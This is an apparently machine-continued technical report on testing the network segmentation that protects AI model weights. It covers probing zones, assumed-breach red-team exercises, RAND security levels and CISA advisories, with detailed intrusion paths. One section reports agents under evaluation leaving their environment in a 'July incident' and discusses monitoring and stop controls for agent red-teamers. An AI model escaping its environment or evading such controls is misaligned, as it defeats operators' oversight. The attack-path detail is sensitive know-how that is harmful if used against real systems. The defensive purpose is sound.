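The developer and the tester also agree on the hours of the test, the probes' source addresses, and what happens if the tester finds signs of a real intruder. Where a test could disrupt production, the Council allows testing in a separate but identical environment. This is a poor substitute for a segmentation test, because a copy of the network won't include forgotten cables or recent exceptions. It is better to test the production network and send probes slowly, so that they don't hold up a training run.

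Next, the tester puts a machine in every zone. In O, it should be an ordinary company laptop with a researcher's settings, since many office networks move unknown devices to a restricted network. In T, a job that the scheduler starts in the usual way can serve as the machine. In S, the tester can use a spare server with the same network settings as the servers that hold weights, which avoids the risk of installing test software on one of them.

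Each machine also needs a positive control, a permitted connection that should succeed. If that connection fails, a lack of response from the other ports is not evidence that they are blocked, because the test machine itself may be unable to send.

| Test machine in | Forbidden destinations | Positive control |
|---|---|---|
| O (office) | T, S, P, M | remote login to A |
| A (access hosts) | O, S, M | packages from P |
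| T (training) | O, A, M | files from S |
| S (storage) | O, A, T, P, M | a test receiver inside S |
| P (package mirror) | O, A, T, S, M | software from the internet |
| M (management) | O | administration of A |

The middle column has 21 entries, one for each forbidden pair. Zone S may not open a connection to any other zone, so its control test stays inside the zone and proves only that the machine can send packets. The tester also has to probe the nine permitted pairs for services that the table doesn't list.

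The tester should probe both directions between two zones, because O→S and S→O can depend on different rules. The Council considers a system connected if it has access to or from the protected zone. For model weights, the outward direction matters at least as much as the inward one, because a thief has to get several terabytes out.

### Reading open, closed and silent ports

A TCP connection starts with a short request, and the sender learns something from the answer.

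| Answer to the probe | Usual meaning | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| acceptance ("open") | the probe arrived and a program is listening | a firewall or proxy answered for the server |
| refusal ("closed") | the probe arrived, but no program is listening | a firewall sent the refusal |
| error message from a router | a filter dropped the probe | the router has no route to the address |
| silence | a filter dropped the probe | nothing has that address, or the boundary blocked only the reply |

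In a scanner's output, "closed" normally means that the packet reached a machine where no program was using the port. A manager who reads "65,530 ports closed" will probably take it as good news, but in a segmentation test it is a failure, because the boundary should have stopped the packets. If somebody starts a program on one of those ports the next day, the laptop can connect to it.

The developer hopes a probe will get no reply, but that result is the hardest to interpret. The tester can resolve most of the ambiguity with a receiver, a machine in the destination zone that records every packet it gets. If the receiver records nothing, something dropped the probe on the way. If it records the probe but the tester gets no reply, the boundary is open in one direction, which may be enough to send data out. Because the receiver has its own address, probing it won't reveal an exception that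 allows traffic to another server.

UDP tests need the receiver even more, because UDP is a protocol without connections. A program that gets an unexpected UDP packet often ignores it, so an open port can look the same as a blocked one. A port with no program behind it should return an error message, but many operating systems limit how often they send these. At one message a second, scanning all 65,536 ports on a single machine would take about 18 hours. Sending properly formed requests for the UDP services that the zones use is more useful. These requests should include name lookups, because OpenAI's stronger boundary failed through a name service.

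Security software can also interfere with the test. If an intrusion prevention system blocks the tester's address after 500 probes, the remaining 65,036 ports won't respond, whatever the firewall rules are. The Council advises companies to configure such systems so that they don't interfere, because the other controls have to hold even when intrusion prevention fails. Repeating the positive control every few minutes will show whether something has started to block the tester.

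### Crossing, repairing and retesting

When a zone that should be isolated turns out to have access, the PCI Security Standards Council lets the company either close the access or have the tester run a full penetration test to find out how far it goes. The tester and the company agree in advance where the test will stop. For the AI developer, a suitable stopping point would be reading a harmless marker file in S.

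Testers also need to try crossing the permitted connections. The Council asks them to try to get past the login controls from segments where authorised users work and from segments where nobody should have access. In the example, the important connection is O→A. Remote-login programs can often forward other connections, and if this feature is on, the jump host may pass a laptop's traffic to every machine that A can reach. The tester can check this with an ordinary researcher's account.

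The PCI Security Standards Council considers a penetration test that finds nothing to be typically a sign of a poor tester. In a segmentation test, however, finding nothing is the desired result, so it can't distinguish a good boundary from a careless test. To check the tester's work, a developer can have someone outside the test team open one unusual port to an isolated receiver that holds no data, and close it after the test. If the tester's report doesn't mention this opening, the report is weak evidence that the other ports are closed. The developer can also connect a harmless unlisted machine to two zones and see whether the tester finds it.

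After the test, the engineers repair the openings and look for the same fault elsewhere, since the habit or template behind one mistake has often produced others. The standard requires a retest. The tester should repeat the probe that got through, try it on similar boundaries, and confirm that the permitted connections still work, because someone is likely to undo a repair that stops researchers from loading their data. The Council notes that if repairs take a long time, the company may need a whole new test because the network has changed in the meantime.

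Finally, the tester removes the accounts and tools that the test required. The engineers should also delete any firewall rules they added for the test machines, or the test will leave new exceptions behind.

### Sampling by type of control

A large company may have hundreds of network segments that should have no access to the protected zone. The PCI Security Standards Council accepts that a tester may be unable to test from all of them, and allows testing from a representative subset if it covers every type of control. In the six-zone example, the types might be a hardware firewall, cloud rules, Kubernetes network policies and InfiniBand partition keys. A tester would try each type from a few places and assume it works the same way elsewhere.

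That is a reasonable assumption about faults in a template. If a script writes the same wrong rule into 200 segments, any one of them will reveal it. It is a bad assumption about exceptions, which usually affect one segment. Suppose that k of N segments have an opening and the tester picks n of them at random. The chance of finding at least one opening is

1 − C(N−k, n) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With N = 200 and n = 20, the tester has a 10% chance of finding a single faulty segment and a 41% chance of finding at least one of five. For a 95% chance of finding a single one, the tester would have to visit 190 of the 200, at which point there is little reason to sample.

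The PCI Security Standards Council deals with part of this problem in its rules for assessors, who check a company's compliance. Assessors must include every variant in the sample, take larger samples where the company has no standard process, and choose different items each time, because testing the same ones every year could leave differences in the rest undetected. The company itself must not apply a requirement to only a sample of its systems.

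Configuration analysis can greatly reduce the number of segments that need individual tests. A program compares the rules of all 200 segments and groups those that permit exactly the same packets. If 197 are identical, the tester can sample from them and test the other three individually. The tester then needs the sample only to check whether real devices follow their configurations, and devices of the same model and software version are more likely to give the same result.

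### The cost of trying every port

Exhaustive probing avoids the question of what to choose, but it takes a long time. If S has a /16 address range, it has 2¹⁶ addresses with 2¹⁶ TCP ports each. A complete sweep from one laptop therefore needs

2¹⁶ × 2¹⁶ = 2³² ≈ 4.3 billion probes.

At 10,000 probes a second, this takes 429,497 seconds, or about five days. If every zone has a range of this size, testing the 21 forbidden pairs one after another takes 104 days. Putting a test machine in each zone and running them in parallel reduces this to 25 days, the time the machines in S and P each need to probe their five forbidden destinations. By then, the earliest results are more than three weeks old.

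Most of those probes go to addresses that no machine uses. If each zone has 500 machines, trying every port on the known machines in one zone takes 55 minutes, and six scanners running in parallel can finish all 21 pairs in under five hours. To look for machines that aren't in the inventory, the tester can try 20 common ports on every address, which takes just over two minutes per pair. This scan could miss an unlisted machine that answers only on an unusual port.

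Even the five-day sweep tests only part of the forbidden traffic. It uses one source address, so it would miss an exception for a single colleague's laptop. Repeating it from all 65,536 office addresses would take almost 900 years. The sweep also leaves out UDP and the newer address format, IPv6. A standard IPv6 subnet has 2⁶⁴ addresses, and trying just one port on each would take about 58 million years at the same speed. IPv6 often has its own access lists, so a boundary that blocks IPv4 traffic can still let IPv6 traffic through.

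Targeted probes start from the configuration instead. For each rule on a boundary, a program chooses packets just inside and just outside the rule's address range and its port range, then calculates which should get through. With 200 rules on each of 21 boundaries and four probes per rule, there are 16,800 probes, which take less than two seconds to send. In the worked filter from the reachability section, one of the probes would go to port 443 on a storage server covered by the exception. If a rule names one particular laptop, the tester can give the test machine that address while the real laptop is off.

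Comparing the probe results with the analysis's predictions makes them more informative. If a probe arrives when the analysis predicted it couldn't, that is evidence that the snapshot is old, the model is wrong, or a device is missing from the files, none of which the analysis could check. If a probe fails when it was predicted to arrive, it might have met a filter whose configuration nobody collected, such as a firewall on the server.

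Targeted probes can miss openings that don't appear in the files used to generate them. If a forgotten router connects O to S, no rule in the snapshot describes it, so the program won't deliberately target the traffic that router lets through. A sweep of the known machines doesn't depend on the rules, so it could still find the opening if the test laptop's traffic happens to go through that router. It makes sense to send targeted probes after every change and sweep the known machines every week or month.

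### What first tests have found

There is little public data on how often segmentation fails its first test. One figure, from a vendor, dates from 2016. SecurityMetrics' *New 3.2 Requirements for Penetration Testing and Segmentation* reports that most of the first-time segmentation checks the company performed that year failed. Companies had wrongly believed that less secure networks, such as guest Wi-Fi, had no access to their card systems.

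SecurityMetrics sells these checks, and it doesn't give the percentage or the number of checks. A failure could also mean anything from one harmless open port to a completely flat network. Even so, the result is plausible. The university operators in the Batfish trial didn't know about the errors in their configurations either, and a company that has never tested a boundary has had no reason to notice that it is open. We can't infer the rate at AI developers from this result, because their staff probably know more about networks than a typical shop's, but their networks also change much faster.

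The value of a pass depends on the evidence behind it. SecurityMetrics tests boundaries made of firewall rules, the most common kind among its customers, by scanning TCP and UDP ports and sending pings. If two networks are separated because there is no route between them, it considers traceroutes sufficient. If they have no physical connection, documentation is typically enough, although some assessors also ask for scans.

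An AI developer shouldn't accept traceroutes or documentation as evidence for its most important boundaries. A traceroute misses backup links, and the test is supposed to check the documentation.

Companies may also want to skip testing a boundary they consider low-risk. SecureTrust's *Penetration Testing of Segmentation Controls for PCI DSS* cautions that a risk assessment often can't settle whether a requirement applies. The same caution makes sense for weights, because companies usually judge a boundary low-risk from the diagram that the test might prove wrong.

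### Yearly tests and continuous probes

A yearly test certifies the network only for the day it is run. An engineer can open a boundary the next morning, and the certificate will stay on file for the rest of the year. The Council partly acknowledges this limitation, since it sets intervals as maximums and recommends testing service providers' segmentation as often as possible. SecurityMetrics suggests quarterly checks where firewall rules change more than twice a year, and some training clusters probably make that many changes in a day.

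Continuous probing works better. The developer leaves a small test machine and a receiver in every zone and repeats the targeted probes around the clock. Sending 16,800 probes every five minutes is only 56 a second, a negligible load even for a modest network. If a change opens O→S on a port that the probes cover, the developer finds out within minutes. The program should generate a new set of probes whenever the configuration changes, or it will keep testing outdated rules.

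A broken probe and a closed boundary both result in no connections, so the positive controls have to run in every round, and their failure has to raise an alert. Otherwise, a crashed test machine will make the boundary look fully closed until someone checks the machine. The scheduler can also run the probe automatically before each isolated evaluation and block the job if the probe reaches the internet.

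Continuous probes don't replace the human tester, because they repeat known checks and don't try to get through a login page or take over a service. The PCI Security Standards Council also states that running an automated tool doesn't by itself satisfy its penetration-testing requirement. Because the probes check for simple failures every five minutes, the tester can spend the yearly or six-monthly test on permitted services, cloud consoles and accounts, where judgement matters more.

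The probe machines can weaken the segmentation. If they all report to a collector in M, the developer has to let every zone open connections to M, which the allowed-flow table forbids. The collector should fetch the results instead, since M may already connect to A, T, S and P. M can't connect to O, so the office results need a separate collector. Monitoring staff will also want to suppress the constant alerts that the probes cause. They should suppress only the alerts that exactly match scheduled probes. If they suppress every alert from the probe machines' addresses, an intruder who takes over one of those machines can scan the network without raising an alert.

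## Designing an assumed-breach exercise that starts from a researcher's laptop

An assumed-breach exercise tests the whole route from a laptop to the weights, including any permitted services, saved logins and mistakes the testers find on the way, whereas a segmentation test mostly checks one boundary at a time. The monitoring staff aren't told in advance, so the exercise tests the intruder claim as well as the path claim.

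### The idea of assuming a breach

By June 2008, a security blog called *Assuming the breach* (2008) had raised the question of whether it might be safer to design a network as if intruders controlled the servers. In December 2010, Debora Plunkett, who headed the Information Assurance Directorate of the US National Security Agency, told a security forum that the agency had to build its systems assuming that adversaries would get in. eWeek described this as old advice at the time. Fox News quoted her as saying that the most sophisticated adversaries would go unnoticed on the agency's networks.

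Microsoft's *Red Teaming* (2014) announced a white paper on "Assume Breach", a strategy the company had already followed for many years. In a talk reported by iTnews' *At Microsoft, red and blue hacker teams battle to control infrastructure*, John Walton, a security manager for Office 365, reasoned that an attack is inevitable, so preventing breaches can't be the whole plan. Microsoft treats every application, service, identity and network as insecure and already compromised. Its red team attacks the live infrastructure without telling the engineers or operators. A separate blue team has to detect the attack and respond as it would to any other, and afterwards the two teams tell each other everything.

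In an assumed-breach exercise, the developer gives testers the initial access that a red team might otherwise have to gain itself, mainly to save time. Suppose the developer in the six-zone example hires testers for 20 working days. If breaking into a laptop takes them 12 days and succeeds half the time, they will have an average of four days to test the boundaries behind the laptop. If the developer gives them a laptop on the first morning, they will have all 20.

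The result is then conditional on the foothold:

P(theft) = P(foothold) × P(weights | foothold).

The exercise provides evidence only about how far an attacker could get from a compromised laptop, not about how likely the compromise is. How far the attacker could get is usually more useful to study, because a large company can't keep the chance of a compromise low for long. If each of 300 laptops has a 1% chance of compromise in a year, and the compromises are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Because the exercise skips the break-in, it won't show whether anybody would have noticed it.

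### The laptop and the account

The testers should get a laptop that the IT department issued in the usual way, with the usual security software. A volunteer from the research staff can work on it for two weeks first, so that it accumulates the saved logins and configuration files that a researcher's laptop would normally have.

A new account is also unrepresentative because it has only the default permissions, whereas a researcher who has changed teams three times may still have permissions from all four teams. The developer can copy a randomly chosen researcher's permissions to a test account. If managers choose an "ordinary researcher" themselves, they will probably choose a careful one.

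The developer also has to decide whether the testers start with a live login session, meaning a connection to an access host that the researcher has already opened with a hardware key. In the attack-graph formula for the six zones, (k ∨ f) ∧ j ∧ r, a live session makes k, the working login, true from the start. The testers then need only j, the ability to submit jobs, and r, those jobs' permission to read the weights, so the exercise tests what the researcher's legitimate access permits. The testers may reach storage without exploiting any flaw or breaking any boundary rule, in which case the developer has to change the permissions, because a better firewall won't help.

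Without a session, the testers have to find a working login or a flaw in the login service (f). Starting this way tests the hardware key, the login service and whatever else the laptop contains. But it is easy to overrate a pass, because a real intruder who controls the laptop can wait until the researcher logs in the next morning. If the developer can test only one kind of start, the live session is the better choice.

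One exercise can include both. In guidance on test plans for banks, the European Central Bank (ECB, 2025) asks for a description of each expected attack path, along with any "leg-ups" (help that the organisers may give the testers), and a deadline for each. In the example, the plan could give the testers five days without a session and then hand them one on the sixth. That way, they won't spend a month at the first boundary, and the record will show that the organisers gave them access to A.

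### A marker file in place of the weights

The testers need an objective that proves they could have taken the weights without exposing them. The objective can be to read a marker file that contains a long random string and sits in checkpoint storage, where training jobs regularly save copies of the model. A tester who can quote the string must have read the file.

The marker needs the same permissions as a real checkpoint. Otherwise, testers might reach it when they couldn't reach a real checkpoint, or fail to reach it when they could. The safest way to get the permissions right is to have an ordinary training job write the marker through the same software that saves the model. The marker also needs the same monitoring as real checkpoints. A special alert on it would make detection look better than it is, because no such alert protects the real files.

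For this reason, the marker shouldn't double as a honeypot, a decoy meant to raise an alarm. RAND recommends honeypots at its third security level and above. One example is a fake copy of the weights on a poorly secured server that employees aren't allowed to use, with an alert if anyone opens the copy. RAND also notes that many experts consider honeypots ineffective. An exercise can provide some evidence on this if the developer places one without telling the testers.

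Testers who retrieve a short string have shown that they can read from storage, but a thief would have to move terabytes. To test whether large transfers are possible, the developer can add a second marker of, say, 20 GB of random data and let the testers try to send it to an outside machine that the developer controls. One arrangement RAND suggests for its third security level lets approved researchers run any code on the weights but limits what each can take out to 1 GB a month. If that limit works, most of the large marker will still be inside when a four-week exercise ends.

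Some secrets are too small for this approach. A limit on transfer speed does not protect a document of a few pages. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to the techniques that make models better or cheaper to train. People keep these techniques in code, documents and their own heads, and some of the files are on researchers' laptops. An attacker who has taken over a laptop may therefore have part of what they want before they cross any boundary. To test whether they could also reach other teams' secrets, the developer can plant a false design document in another team's files and see whether the testers can read it.

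### Protecting the training jobs

Microsoft tests its live systems, and the *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), the ECB's guide to red-team tests on financial companies, also specifies live production systems. As with segmentation tests, a copy of the cluster would be a poor substitute for the real one because it would lack the old permissions, the forgotten keys and the monitoring staff on a normal shift.

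The possible damage varies enormously. Suppose a training job runs on 10,000 graphics processors that cost $2 an hour each, and it saves a checkpoint every hour. If a tester crashes the job, the developer loses at most an hour of work, or $20,000, plus the time to restart. A tester who damages the storage system could destroy months of checkpoints. The rules should therefore be strictest for writing to storage (S) and for anything in the management zone (M):

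- Testers may read in S but write only to a directory of their own.
- They submit jobs at low priority, within an ordinary researcher's quota.
- If a step might crash a machine, they try it only on a machine that the scheduler has emptied.
- In M, they stop at the first successful login.
- They ask before using a credential that belongs to a real person.
- They leave other companies' systems alone.

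A real intruder would ignore these rules, so the testers should record every step that a rule kept them from taking. For instance, if they had to stop after logging in to M, the developer should assume that they could have reached S, because M administers it.

A small informed group, called the control team in banking tests, runs the exercise. According to the ECB's *TIBER-EU* (2025) guidance, this team makes the decisions, manages escalations and needs a way to find out what the defenders are doing, since its members usually aren't defenders. Four people would be enough in the example: the exercise lead, a cluster operator who can recognise a job in trouble, a monitoring manager who isn't on shift, and an executive who can order a stop.

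This group also has to tell the test apart from a real intrusion. The testers log each action with its time and source address. When the monitoring staff report something suspicious, a member of the group compares the report with the log. If nothing in the log matches, there may be a real intruder, and the exercise stops. If an entry matches, the group should say nothing until the staff have decided how to respond, because otherwise the exercise will measure only how quickly they report. Staff who learn the dates of an exercise may also dismiss a real alert as part of it.

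The group should stop the exercise in a few other situations as well:

- A training job fails or slows down and nobody can explain why within 15 minutes.
- The testers find that they can open real weights. They report it without copying anything.
- The defenders are about to do something expensive, such as shutting down the cluster.
- The testers have gone outside the agreed scope.

Reading the marker isn't on the list, so if testers reach it on day 8, they can spend the remaining 12 days looking for a different path.

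The testers can still use the remaining time after a stop. The ECB (2025) allows limited "purple teaming", in which the testers work openly with the defenders, if continuing in secret would risk data, assets or critical services and the test couldn't otherwise go on. The control team's lead has to suspend the test first, and a test manager has to approve the change. For the AI developer, this would be a reasonable way to examine M, where a mistake could affect every machine. The developer would learn whether the path exists, but not whether anyone would have noticed the testers using it.

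After the exercise, the testers use their log to remove their tools, accounts, keys and leftover jobs, and an engineer who wasn't on the team checks the removal against the log. The developer replaces every credential the testers saw, including those they never used, and compares snapshots of the boundary rules from before and after the exercise to see whether anyone left an opening. The testers' notes now describe how to reach the weights, so the developer should keep very few copies and store them as carefully as the weights.

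### The record for each boundary

A one-line result, such as "the testers did not reach the weights", throws away most of what the exercise found out. The record needs a row for each boundary. An invented example might look like this:

| Boundary | Attempted | Crossed | Blocked by | Detected | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O→S | yes | no | firewall | alert, nobody acted | 2 hours |
| O→M | yes | no | firewall | alert, laptop cut off after 50 minutes | 3 hours |
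| O→A | yes | no (session given on day 6) | hardware key | no | 5 days |
| A→T | yes | yes, with an ordinary job | · | no | 1 hour |
| T→S | yes | yes, marker read | · | alert after 10 minutes, access cut after 3 hours | 4 days |
| T→P→internet | no | · | · | · | · |

The table has a separate "attempted" column because readers can easily mistake an empty "crossed" column for a closed boundary. Nobody tried to send data out through the package mirror (P), so the exercise provides no evidence about that route.

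The testers should also note briefly how each crossing happened. They got from A to T by submitting a job, which every researcher may do, so the lack of an alert isn't a fault, but it would be if they had exploited a flaw in the scheduler. For a blocked attempt, the testers should record what stopped it, so that the engineers can check whether it was the control they expected or just chance, such as a server being off.

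"Detected" can mean that an alert fired, that a person read it, or that somebody cut the access, and each of these happens at its own time. How much a thief could have taken depends on the time between the crossing and the cut, which was three hours in the T→S row. At 10 gigabits per second, a thief could have copied 13.5 terabytes in that time and would have had the whole model even though the monitoring worked. At 1 gigabit per second, the thief would have had 1.35 terabytes, which might or might not be the whole model.

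A security textbook from Packt defines two common measures for the testers' side. Mean time to compromise is the average time from the start of the attack until the testers compromise the target, and mean time to privilege escalation is the average time from the same start until they have administrator rights on it. Both averages include only successful attempts, so they exclude any boundary that held for the whole exercise. It's better to write "not crossed in 5 days" in the row for that boundary.

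### Turning a finding into a permanent check

Suppose the testers read the marker because an old group permission let every researcher's jobs open the checkpoint directory. An engineer can remove the permission in a minute, but somebody may restore it by accident next month. The developer therefore turns the finding into a check that runs by itself:

1. An engineer writes the finding as a rule that is either true or false: "a job from an ordinary researcher's account cannot read the checkpoint directory".
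2. The engineer writes a small job that tries to read the marker from a test account, and runs it before the repair. It should succeed. If it doesn't, the check isn't testing what the testers found.
3. The engineer removes the permission and runs the job again. This time the system should refuse.
4. The engineer extends the check to every checkpoint directory and every kind of researcher account.
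5. The scheduler runs the check every hour and after every change to storage. Each run includes a positive control, a read that should succeed.
6. A named person receives the alert when a forbidden read succeeds.

Step 2 is the easiest to skip, because engineers want to close a path to the weights immediately. If they can't wait, they can reproduce the fault later in a directory that contains only a marker.

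The check can also test the monitoring. Microsoft's red team built a tool that repeats a growing set of predefined attacks in certain Microsoft 365 environments, and the blue team compares the resulting signals with the ones it expected. In the example, when the system refuses to let someone read the marker, it should produce a log entry and perhaps an alert. If the log entry is missing, the permission is correct but the monitoring has a gap.

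The engineers should also add the finding to the attack graph. If the graph had r as false for ordinary researchers, its input was wrong, and other permissions from the same source may be wrong too. Some findings can't become an automated check. For example, if a helpful colleague read out a login code over the phone, the developer will need to train staff and run another exercise.

### The statistics of a pass

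Suppose the testers fail to get from the laptop into storage. To see how much this proves, assume that every comparable exercise has the same probability p of a crossing, and that the results are independent. The probability of no crossing in n exercises is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If p were any higher, a clean record of n exercises would happen less than one time in 20.

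| Exercises without a crossing | 95% upper bound on the crossing rate | Time needed at two a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 6 months |
| 4 | 53% | 2 years |
| 10 | 26% | 5 years |
| 29 | 10% | 14½ years |
| 59 | 5% | 29½ years |

One clean exercise is therefore compatible with a network in which testers would cross the boundary in 19 out of 20 such exercises. Even ten clean exercises don't rule out a crossing rate of one in four. No developer will run 59 exercises on the same network, so this method can't show that the rate is low.

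The upper bound should be higher than 26%, because the exercises aren't independent. If the same company tests the same network twice a year, its staff bring the same habits and tools each time. If they miss a path in January, they will probably miss it again in July. If nothing changed between exercises, the tenth would add nothing to the first. If ten exercises contain as much information as two independent ones, the upper bound rises to 78%. Changing the team, the laptop and the starting account each time makes the results less dependent, but also less comparable.

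The assumption that p is constant is also doubtful. If the developer repairs a path or rebuilds part of the cluster, p changes, and the earlier results no longer describe the current network. The bound also applies only to exercises of the same kind, so it doesn't cover an intelligence service with a year to work and a few unknown flaws to exploit.

A crossing needs no such calculation, because if the testers read the marker, a path existed and the developer knows where it was. Finding even one path can lead to a repair, a permanent check and a search for similar faults, while a pass leads to no specific action. A manager who treats a pass as the goal also gives everyone a reason to make the next exercise easier, for example by shortening the schedule or using a cleaner laptop. The report to management should start with the paths the testers found and the boundaries they didn't attempt.

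The rows of the record accumulate faster than the overall results. If the testers make 12 forbidden crossings over several exercises and the monitoring staff detect all 12, the same formula gives an upper bound of 22% on the share they miss. Those crossings aren't independent either, because one good analyst on the right shift may have made most of the detections.

### What RAND and the EU ask for

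RAND's benchmarks for protecting weights become much more demanding with each level:

| Level | Testing | Independent security layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the company's own team looks for flaws at least once a year | · |
| 2 | an accredited outside organisation reviews and tests the system before it counts as secure | · |
| 3 | continuous penetration testing, plus a well-funded elite outside team | 2 |
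| 4 | automated and manual attempts to get the weights out, and testers with experience of foreign intelligence services | 4 |
| 5 | a dedicated team searches for unknown flaws | 8 |

At the third level, the outside team receives employee credentials, the system's design and code, and any other access that would let it test more of the system. The team uses the employee credentials to test insider threats, so this level is similar to starting with a live session.

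In RAND's idea of independent layers, each layer is supposed to hold even if all the others fail. Testers therefore have to test each one separately, and the failure of any one counts as a failure of the whole system. An exercise that starts from a laptop can't do this alone, because if the hardware key stops the testers at A, they never reach the storage permissions. So the developer also needs exercises that start on an access host or inside a training job.

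At the fourth level, the manual test starts instead on the server that holds the weights, and the team looks for ways out. In the automated version, sometimes called blue-dye testing, a program inside the protected environment keeps trying to copy itself and contact a machine on the internet. Both tests would still be useful if an intruder came in by a route nobody had imagined.

The European Union's rules for finance, under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), are more specific about timing. According to A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025), significant institutions must undergo threat-led penetration testing, which imitates the methods of real attackers, at least every three years. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (European Commission, 2025; Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) requires at least 12 weeks of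 active testing, and longer for a larger or more complex company. Both the control team and the supervising authority must approve the plan first. The testers and defenders must then hold a joint exercise within ten weeks of the end of active testing.

These rules don't cover model weights, but an AI developer can measure its own plans against them. The 12 weeks include time for breaking in, so an exercise that starts on a laptop could reasonably be shorter. Three years between exercises is too long for a training cluster, which may have new hardware, software and staff by then. The requirement for outside approval may be the most useful part to copy, because it keeps a company from choosing an exercise it expects to pass.

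### Continuous red-teaming by AI agents

OpenAI plans to use AI agents to run such tests far more often. In the plan it published after the July incident, OpenAI said it was developing tools that use its own models to regularly test the security of its research environments, including software components, supporting services and configurations. It was making the first assessments through its existing red-team processes and working towards "more autonomous and continuous agentic red teaming".

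The plan also includes decoys that raise an alert when touched, automated probers that regularly test controls, and a tool for halting evaluations by type of workload, agent or task. OpenAI aims for the monitors that read its models' reasoning to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. If both steps take the full time, a link of 10 gigabits per second can carry 4.5 terabytes in that hour. An exercise can measure whether staff meet these targets at night, and whether the targets are short enough for the links involved.

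Agents could run more exercises in a week than a human team could in a decade. If 1,000 agent exercises produced no crossing, the formula would give an upper bound of 0.3%, but that number would mean very little because 1,000 copies of one model probably share blind spots even more than ten exercises by the same company do. The developer can vary the model, the instructions and the starting point, but it should still bring in people who look for things the agents don't. Speed is the more convincing benefit, because an agent that tests a boundary an hour after an engineer changes it may find a new path before an intruder does.

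An agent that tries to cross boundaries on a live cluster is also a risk itself, as the July incident showed when agents under evaluation left their environment. A human tester can notice that a training job is having problems and hold back, but the developer can't count on an agent to do so. The developer therefore has to enforce the rules of the exercise with technical limits: credentials that work only on the systems in scope, no write access to real checkpoints, a separate block on outside connections, and a stop control that doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. Someone should test those limits with the agents' own credentials before the first exercise. It also seems wise to start with single boundaries and harmless markers, and to let agents attempt the whole path from the laptop to storage only after the stop control has worked in practice.

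## What red-team assessments and controlled trials have found

Companies rarely publish the results of exercises on their own networks. The most detailed public accounts come from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), whose red team imitates intruders at American organisations and sometimes publishes the results in an advisory. Three of these advisories describe in detail which boundaries failed and which held.

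| Advisory | Organisation | First way in | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA23-059A | an infrastructure operator with many sites ("the multi-site operator") | phishing emails | 3 months in 2022 |
| AA24-193A | a large federal agency | an unpatched web server and, separately, a phishing email | about 8 months in 2023, including 3 months of work with the defenders |
| AA24-326A | an infrastructure operator with industrial equipment ("the industrial operator") | a backdoor that somebody else had left on a web server | about 3 months |

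In all three cases the team began outside the network, so only the later phases resemble an assumed-breach exercise. The early phases support assuming a breach. At the multi-site operator, CISA (2023) found nothing easy to exploit on more than three million internet addresses, but two of the seven employees sent a tailored phishing email let the team in.

The industrial operator's security software stopped the phishing attempt. The team then found a hidden page on a web server that let any visitor run commands on that server. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* traces the page to an earlier programme in which outsiders looked for flaws in the operator's systems. A security test had probably left the page behind, which is a good reason to check the clean-up after an exercise.

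### Crossings through management systems and shared files

The multi-site operator had firewalls between its sites and between the subnets within them. The team got past many of them through the system that installs software on the operator's Windows machines. The firewall rules let a central server exchange file-sharing traffic with similar servers at every other site, so controlling it gave the team a route to every site. At one site, the team also crossed between a public and a private subnet through the domain controllers (the servers that check Windows logins), which were the only machines that could cross between the two.

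An allowed-flow table would probably have listed all of these connections as permitted. They resemble those that the management zone (M) may open in the six-zone example. At the industrial operator, a management server similarly contained a key that opened six sensitive systems, each in a separate address range. Better firewalls between those ranges would not have helped much if the management server still had to reach all six.

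The industrial operator also had a file share containing the home directories of hundreds of Linux users. Such shares normally treat the administrator of a connected machine as an ordinary user, but the operator had turned this protection off for a few old systems. Once the team had root access to the web server, it could read every user's files. It found 61 private login keys, which gave it access to accounts including two with root access to hundreds of servers. Guo and colleagues warn of nearly the same weakness in high-performance computing storage. A developer whose researchers keep their home directories on a shared file system should therefore test for it.

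CISA concluded that the industrial operator had not properly separated its internet-facing zone from its internal network, or its Linux machines from its Windows machines. The operator didn't report noticing when the team scanned ports from an internal workstation. CISA added that proper segmentation would have prevented the workstation from communicating with the scan's targets.

At the federal agency, CISA found that internal servers could reach almost any other machine in the Windows network, whatever its purpose or location. The most sensitive servers had no noticeable extra restrictions. While working with the red team, the agency's staff also discovered that several firewalls had been accidentally misconfigured or disabled. A segmentation test could catch both problems. A reachability analysis might have found the misconfigured firewalls, but it would miss a disabled one if the snapshot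 contained only the rules and not whether the device was applying them.

The agency gave some groups of administrators separate jump hosts, but the administrators of ordinary servers sometimes shared one with the administrators of the whole Windows network. The team took over a jump host that server administrators used, waited for a more powerful administrator to log in, and gained control of the entire Windows network. An AI developer would have the same problem if its researchers and cluster administrators shared access hosts.

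The team then moved from the agency to other organisations. The agency's network trusted a partner's network, which in turn trusted a second partner's. An account from the first partner had too few privileges to be useful there, but it helped the team take over a machine at the second. CISA notes that ordinary audits rarely test such paths because several organisations own the networks and legal agreements hinder testing. For an AI developer, the partners might be a cloud provider or a contractor that labels data. Their connections belong in the closure calculation even if the developer isn't allowed to test the partners' networks.

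### Boundaries that held

The multi-site operator gave the team two sensitive servers as objectives, and the team reached neither. At one server, the team had what looked like a working password, but the login also required a second-factor code. The assessment ended before the team could try to bypass this requirement. An earlier attempt from a different workstation had also failed, for unknown reasons.

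The team had what CISA calls a "seemingly viable" plan for the other server but no time to carry it out. The operator's documentation listed a range of 65,536 cloud addresses as trusted, and the team was able to get one of them from the same cloud provider. An administrator's workstation also had an open session to a jump host. CISA's team believes such sessions would have given it access to every machine that the users of the compromised workstations could reach. An exercise with a live session tests this situation from the first day.

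CISA lists the segmentation of these servers among the operator's strengths. The operator kept direct access to them on separate networks, and their administrators used workstations with local firewalls. Those controls probably slowed the team down, but the second factor is the only one we know stopped an attempt. The plan for the other server might have worked if the team had had a fourth month.

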